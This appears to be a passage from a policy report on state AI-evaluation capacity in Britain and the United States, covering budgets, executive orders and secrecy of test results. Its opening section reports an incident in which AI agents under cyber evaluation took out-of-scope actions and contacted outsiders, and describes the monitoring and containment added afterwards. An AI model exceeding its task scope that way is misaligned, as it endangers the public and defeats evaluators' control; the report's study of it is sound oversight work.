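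AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The investigation found no real-world harm, and the most serious attempts failed. Several of them failed, though, because people outside the institute were careful, not because a technical barrier stopped them.

The institute's test setup was part of the cause. It had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it exceeded its scope. General security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

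The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, lists the changes it made before resuming them. Staff tightened the controls on internet access, which used to be the default in these tests, and now have to justify granting it. They added live monitoring that can block an agent that goes out of scope. They also redesigned the evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and added extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Several of the institute's teams worked on this with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. That week the institute was able to resume "most evaluation activity", with more security work still to come.

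If the pause began on the day of the incident, it lasted about nine weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the middle of that period. UK AISI's findings in the launch report covered whether the model would attack outsiders, not how capable it was at hacking. The pause may explain the lack of capability findings, although the institute has not said which tests it counted as highest-risk. Its results for Astra on the Zero Energy network came out in December.

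Four agreements were again in force throughout the nine weeks. Both developers whose models had misbehaved were still working with the institute, which said it was investigating the incident with them. Even so, the government could do less than it could in July.

Although the pause was a precaution, it reduced the testing the institute could responsibly do. The institute still had its staff, networks and question sets, and it could presumably have resumed testing early if ministers had thought the need was urgent enough, but only by accepting a risk to the public that it had just judged too high. Similarly, a biology laboratory with a broken containment system still has its scientists, but it can't responsibly handle dangerous samples until someone repairs the system.

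The decline may also have started before the pause. UK AISI's containment had seemed good enough for earlier models but was not good enough for Mythos 5, and the institute learned this only when an agent contacted strangers. Nothing in its laboratory got worse in July. Capacity therefore depends on which model a government has to test, and a government that does not improve its testing loses some capacity with each new generation. The terms of a signed memorandum, by contrast, stay the same whatever the next model can do.

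By November, UK AISI was probably in a better position than before the incident. It had new controls and monitoring, was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network, and planned an independent review by METR, the non-profit evaluator. The incident is therefore good evidence that capacity can change while agreements stay the same. It gives little reason to think UK AISI is a weak institute, because many testers would have missed the behaviour and some would have kept quiet about it.

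### Five American agreements on $10 million a year

In the United States, the number of agreements grew, but the centre's resources apparently did not keep up. CAISI was in turmoil when it announced the three new agreements in May 2026. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, and other staff had left.

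According to the same story, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's implied budget of roughly $80 million. The figures may not cover the same things, because CAISI can borrow experts whose salaries other agencies pay, but that would hardly explain an eightfold difference.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with testing or research agreements | 4 | 5 |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, implied by the AP's ratio | $10 million |
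| Technical staff | More than 100 (mid-2026) | Unclear, after departures |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Chief executive in post | Acting director, after one firing and one resignation |

The United States would rank first by agreements, but Britain would be far ahead by money. Neither ranking measures capacity, though money buys things that testing requires. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 of them and leaves nothing for computing or outside contractors. The cost of running models matters less. At the median price, UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, far less than the cost of the months of work spent building the network.

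Britain's capacity grew without any published agreements. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, less than a year after the government had only one frontier AI researcher. Britain had not yet published a memorandum with any developer.

UK AISI has also had departures. Geoffrey Irving was one of its research directors in 2024, and by October 2026 Butcher was describing him as its former chief scientist. With over 100 technical staff, it can cope with losing one leader more easily than a small centre can cope with losing two directors in a year.

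The American case is weaker than the British ones in that it lacks earlier budgets and headcounts. Without them, it is impossible to say how far the centre's resources fell in 2026, or whether its funding had always been low. If the budget was the same before May, the amount for each developer with an agreement fell from $5 million to $2 million. That would mean the centre had more work, but it would not establish that its ability had fallen.

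Despite its management problems, the centre also published assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 between July and September, which a team that could no longer test models would not have been able to produce. Some of the work may have depended on people who later left, but the assessments are still a reason not to infer too much from a vacancy at the top.

By August, ABC News reports, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might have its own reasons to want a well-funded federal tester, for example if it preferred one to a range of state regulators. But OpenAI had worked with the centre for two years and was in a good position to know where the centre was short of people.

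Something other than capacity could explain the rise in agreements. Axios noted that CAISI announced the new agreements a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring developers to clear new models with the government. Companies that expected compulsory reviews had a reason to volunteer first, whether or not the centre was ready for them. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would apply under the agreements.

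### Whether American capacity moved to other agencies

Defenders of the American arrangements can reply that the centre's budget is the wrong measure of what the government can test, because the government may have moved its testing to agencies with more money, more hackers and classified computers. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* reported that what became the June executive order would empower intelligence and other agencies to review advanced models. The final order made the NSA, CISA and the Treasury responsible for setting up classified testing, and gave the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only a consultative role.

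The reply is plausible. NSA and CISA specialists had already helped test o1 in 2024, so the skills existed outside CAISI. The September request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them also suggests that some agency was doing the reviews. Two former officials told the AP that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding.

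The Brennan Center doubts that the new agencies are ready. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA has avoided deep cuts but lost leaders in a purge in 2025. The Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. The order does not specify how it would staff or fund the work at CISA or the NSA. The Brennan Center is a critic of the administration, and its analysis dates from June, before the agencies had time to build anything. Outsiders can't easily check whether matters have improved. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

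The number of agreements CAISI has signed can't settle this dispute because it doesn't measure how well other agencies can test models. If those agencies haven't become good at testing, the country added agreements with three developers in a day without adding much ability to examine their models.

The reply also applies mostly to hacking. The NSA and CISA specialise in computer security and the Treasury in finance, so moving the tests to them would do little to show whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A staff shortage at the centre is therefore likely to do more damage to testing in biology, where the new arrangements can replace less of the centre's work.

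## How confidentiality and classification hide results

UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology in 2024 and withheld the results from its joint report with US AISI. Readers can infer that the institute had access to the model and ran a test, but not what the questions were, how well Sonnet answered or whether Anthropic changed anything afterwards. US AISI's results are no substitute, because it used public questions about general laboratory skills. Biology results will probably be withheld again, because the reasons not to publish a test are stronger the more directly it bears on weapons. The published results will therefore tend to be the ones that matter least to a minister worried about pathogens.

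Governments withhold results under two kinds of secrecy. Commercial confidentiality is a promise to a developer not to reveal what officials learn about its products, and the developer can release them from it. Results are classified when the state decides that disclosing them would harm national security, and officials who disclose them anyway can go to prison even if the developer consents. The British gap seems more likely to be due to dangerous detail than to a promise to Anthropic, but either would have left the same gap. An institute can also choose not to publish, as UK AISI does with most of its results.

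| Link in the chain | What commercial confidentiality can hide | What classification can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | The terms, though rarely the signing | Terms that concern secret work |
| Access granted | Dates, model versions and depth of access | Which models an agency holds |
| Test run | Tests of unreleased products | The tests, and sometimes the fact that they took place |
| Valid finding | Details that would reveal trade secrets | The method, the score and the threshold for concern |
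| Finding used | Repairs, unless the developer describes them | Advice to ministers and any action by security agencies |

American test results were hard for the public to see well before any were classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that NIST's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. But if a result is only commercially confidential, at least two parties know it, and either may publish it later. OpenAI, for example, released UK AISI's figures on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks before the institute published its own account. If the state classifies a result, however, the developer may never see it.

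### Executive Order 14409

President Trump made classification central to American testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

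The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a company ask whether a model in development would qualify. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company can also help choose those partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order states that it creates no licensing or approval requirement.

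The order sets a maximum of 30 days, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. A developer that allowed two days would still comply, unless the framework sets a minimum.

Under the order's only provision on sharing results, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for publishing the assessments or reporting them to Congress. Senator Budd's office read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate. The wording is ambiguous, but the director's power seems to be about which models qualify, so it is unclear who decides on sharing.

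Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini wrote in WSGR Data Advisor that developers may therefore learn little about how the government evaluated their models. The order sets no deadline for an answer, and a company has few ways to challenge a designation. A designation could also lead to export controls, since the lawyers consider a covered model a strong candidate for them.

Keeping results from developers also removes a check on the tests. When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a software problem made a dangerous model look almost harmless, and outsiders already had reason to doubt the score. A classified benchmark can go wrong in the same way, and far fewer people could notice. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so outside experts cannot catch its errors.

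The benchmark covers only hacking. Agencies can classify biology results under other rules, but the order does not create a biology test or assign one to anybody.

### The framework and the records case

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics were also secret.

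After officials met leading technology companies the next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. A sensible reason for this may be that the government can download an open model without anyone's help. But it can do so only once the weights are public, when nobody can recall them.

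By September, a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

Unlike withholding a biology score, keeping the framework secret hides the terms of access as well as the results. The framework governs which models companies offer, when they offer them and for how long. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review period was too short. Without the framework, outsiders can't check the criteria or the period, and they know only what companies and officials choose to reveal about who takes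 part.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that the group had sued federal agencies. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the text redacted. He learned mainly that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

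Later that month the government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in the case, but it did not lead to the framework's release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then sent Protect Democracy a letter declining to hand over key documents.

The refusal to release the framework reveals very little about the government's ability to test models. American law lets agencies withhold classified material, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. A rigorous framework would contain all three, but with its text blacked out, readers could not distinguish it from a thin one.

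### The halt to CAISI's reports

The order also affected CAISI, the one American body that had been publishing evaluations. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. CAISI was expected to continue its internal evaluations and its work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

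In November, the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News. That seems to conflict with NIST's website, which has three assessments of models dated after the reported halt. The table lists the evaluations of particular models published since the centre was created.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
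| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 (with UK AISI) | United States | Yes |
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | No |
| After tests in November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | No |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | China | Only before the weights were public |
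| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | No |

The reports that appeared after June were substantial. CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint findings on Kimi K3 as late as 12 August.

The simplest explanation is that the halt applied only to American models, or to models from developers that have agreements with CAISI. This is an inference, because the instruction does not appear to be public. It fits the narrower wording in the Associated Press story, which says Congress asked in August why the centre had stopped releasing reports on "certain AI systems". A complete halt until the framework was ready in August would not fit, because two of the reports came out in July, though officials could have lifted the halt early and then imposed it again. NIST lists no new model assessment between 17 September and late November, so publication may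 have stopped by the time of the Associated Press story, but ten weeks without a report is not unusual for the centre.

The centre still published some documents. In October it issued guidance on handling incidents with AI agents, and on 24 November, 16 days after the story, it published a draft on test methods.

The last public report devoted to an American model was on o1, almost 18 months before the halt. If the halt covered only American models, it made an existing lack of reports official policy.

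The number of evaluations CAISI publishes does not show how open it is. CAISI published three between the start of 2025 and the reported halt, and three more in the 14 weeks after the halt, so it was publishing more often just after officials reportedly told it to publish less.

Selective publication gives readers good evidence that CAISI can test open Chinese models, but almost none about what it can do with an unreleased American one. It can also distort their picture of the models, because the published reports detail the Chinese models' weaknesses and use American models mainly for comparison. The reports mostly find that Chinese models lag behind American ones, which may well be true. But CAISI no longer publishes the kind of report that would reveal a serious flaw in an American model's safeguards.

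CAISI's reports on Chinese models still reveal some information about American ones. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores for three named American models with their outside filters disabled, which is more than NIST has published about those models anywhere else on its list. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". CAISI chooses these comparisons to show how a Chinese model measures up, so they leave out whatever else it learned about the American models.

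### More than 40 evaluations and five reports

NIST reported on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By that date CAISI had published five: the two joint reports of 2024, the September 2025 report on three DeepSeek models, and one report each on V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. Some accounts have since treated the number completed as the number published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, describes "a public track record of more than forty evaluations".

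"More than 40" means at least 41, so the published share was at most 5/41, or about 12%. A generous count, which treats each DeepSeek model separately and adds the safeguard tests that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025, gives nine, or at most 22%. NIST has not explained what its total included, and the share would be lower if it left out the 2024 work or the Chinese models.

A count of published reports is therefore a lower bound on activity. Before NIST gave its total, an outsider who had read every published report could have concluded only that CAISI had completed at least five evaluations, and would have missed at least seven-eighths of them. Nor can we use these counts to compare countries' activity, because each country chooses how much to publish. An institute that ran six evaluations and published them all would appear more active than CAISI did in May.

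The reports reveal even less about the quality of the unpublished evaluations. Suppose there were exactly 41 evaluations and the five published ones were all competent. The share of competent evaluations could then be anywhere from 12% (5/41), if none of the other 36 was competent, to 100%, if they all were. A reader can't narrow this range without knowing how NIST chose what to publish.

A random choice would have been much more informative. If only 23 of the 41 evaluations were competent, the chance that five picked at random would all be competent is

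C(23, 5) / C(41, 5) = 33,649 / 749,398 ≈ 4.5%

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from n. A reader who saw five good reports could then be about 95% confident that at least 24 of the 41, or 59%, were competent. The same five reports would support a minimum of 59% instead of 12%.

Statisticians would call the hidden results "missing not at random", because whether a result is hidden probably depends on what it is. Officials are more likely to classify a dangerous finding, which makes the models look safer than they are. An institute has little wish to publish a test that broke down, and leaving it out makes its staff look more skilled. But the institute's best work may use secret weapons knowledge, and hiding that work makes the staff look less skilled. Because these omissions bias the published record in different ways, readers can't correct for them by assuming that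 the hidden results are generally better or worse than the published ones.

The lack of a report is no better a guide to what CAISI tested. If CAISI publishes nothing on American models regardless of what it finds, a missing report on GPT-6 Astra is equally likely whether the centre examined the model thoroughly or not at all.

### The case for secrecy

A useful biology report might have to explain which steps a model gets right in making a pathogen. Someone planning an attack could use the report to choose a model and decide what to ask it. Even a short public finding carries some of this risk. CAISI announced in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help build cyber-attacks, and criminals could read that as easily as defenders.

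Publishing CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI's fix would have put users at risk. A model that finds flaws in other people's software raises the same problem on a larger scale. The June order set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of patches, and publishing everything in its queue would be reckless.

Secret tests stay useful longer because developers can't train models on them. A classified NSA benchmark has this advantage and can also draw on real operations.

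Developers also have secrets to protect. The government may hold a copy of a product worth billions before its release. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about model design, training data and their own safety tests. A leak would help competitors and foreign intelligence services.

The most important argument for confidentiality may be that companies cooperate more openly in private. American and British testing is voluntary, so a company that expects to read about its failures in a government report may send its next model late, with the safeguards on, or not at all. The public would then get more detailed reports, but the tests would be weaker and the government would know less.

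### The replies

Senator Budd accepted much of this in his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, supporting the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praising the NSA's expertise. He asked only that CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and that they let it publish "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published findings are useful. Researchers and test designers build on them, and businesses had been able to avoid DeepSeek's models because CAISI had published the models' security flaws.

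Protect Democracy is more concerned about abuse of power. Its lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few officials and companies are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and that openness would prevent some mistakes. Stan argues that companies that have read the framework can prepare for it while their smaller competitors can't. There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework corruptly, but its secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

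The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and information about cyber threats in federal systems creates a target. Classification makes this information harder to steal, but a successful theft would expose more of it as the government collects more.

The argument about cooperation is hard to test because nobody can see what companies would have shared under other rules, but British experience counts against its strongest version. UK AISI works with the same American developers and continues to publish comparisons of open models with named closed ones. It was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks after it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, so that unflattering report evidently did not end its relationship with OpenAI. Companies may still withhold things that outsiders don't know to ask for, such as details of training.

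Most of the reasons for secrecy also justify less of it than they are used to defend. Details of a software flaw need to stay secret until there is a patch, and test questions for as long as the institute uses them. A method for making a pathogen may need to stay secret indefinitely. These reasons don't justify hiding how many days an agency had a model, whether the model's safeguards were on, or which companies the framework covers. The threshold for a covered model is a harder case, because a developer that knew the threshold could try to present a model so that it scored just below.

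### Ways to disclose part of a result

Publishing counts is the easiest form of partial disclosure, though NIST's total of more than 40 tests conveys little. Readers would have learned far more if NIST had split it by subject, by the developer's country and by whether the test came before or after release. CAISI could also report how many flaws it passed to developers and how many they fixed. These figures would be almost useless to an attacker. But an institute can inflate a count by dividing its work into smaller pieces, and no count can show that the tests were sound.

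An institute can also publish its methods without its results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, describes how to measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when a model helps them. Outside experts can judge whether a trial designed this way would detect a dangerous model, so the draft is some evidence of the staff's understanding. But it doesn't show whether CAISI has run such a trial on a leading model, or how closely any trial followed the design.

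NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The agencies wrote the guidance to help industry, but on a plain reading it would also apply to a government laboratory whose agents got out of control. UK AISI published a detailed report after its own incident in July, which suggests that a state tester can share information publicly without giving away its tests.

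Delaying publication works well for flaws that somebody can repair, and the delay can be short. UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results on 1 December, and CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after completing it. Delay works less well in biology, where there is no patch for a published recipe. It might still allow UK AISI to release an overall biology score for Sonnet, which newer models overtook long ago, if the score did not expose questions still in use. Any system of delayed publication needs a deadline and a named official who has to justify missing it, or the delay can easily become permanent.

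When publication would never be safe, people with security clearance can check the work on the public's behalf. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the NSA's standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about any model.

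The extra review would take time, which is a problem if the government has a model for 30 days at most. The federation considers the delay manageable because the contracts and facilities are already in place. A bigger weakness is that these centres work for the defence agencies they would be checking. They are independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but less so of the government. They could catch a faulty test, as the Japanese staff did by reading their logs, but they might be reluctant to tell an important client that its whole approach was poor.

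Congress can question the agencies, and it began asking about the missing reports in August. The June order doesn't require a report to Congress, so members have to ask for one or pass a law. In a closed session, they could ask whether the NSA received a given model before its release, whether it found anything that would have justified a delay, and what the company did about it. Published scores don't provide this information about access and use. Members would have more trouble judging whether the tests were any good, since few of them have staff who could read a log of an agent's commands. An assessor with a security clearance could advise them, but voters would still have to rely on the committee's word.
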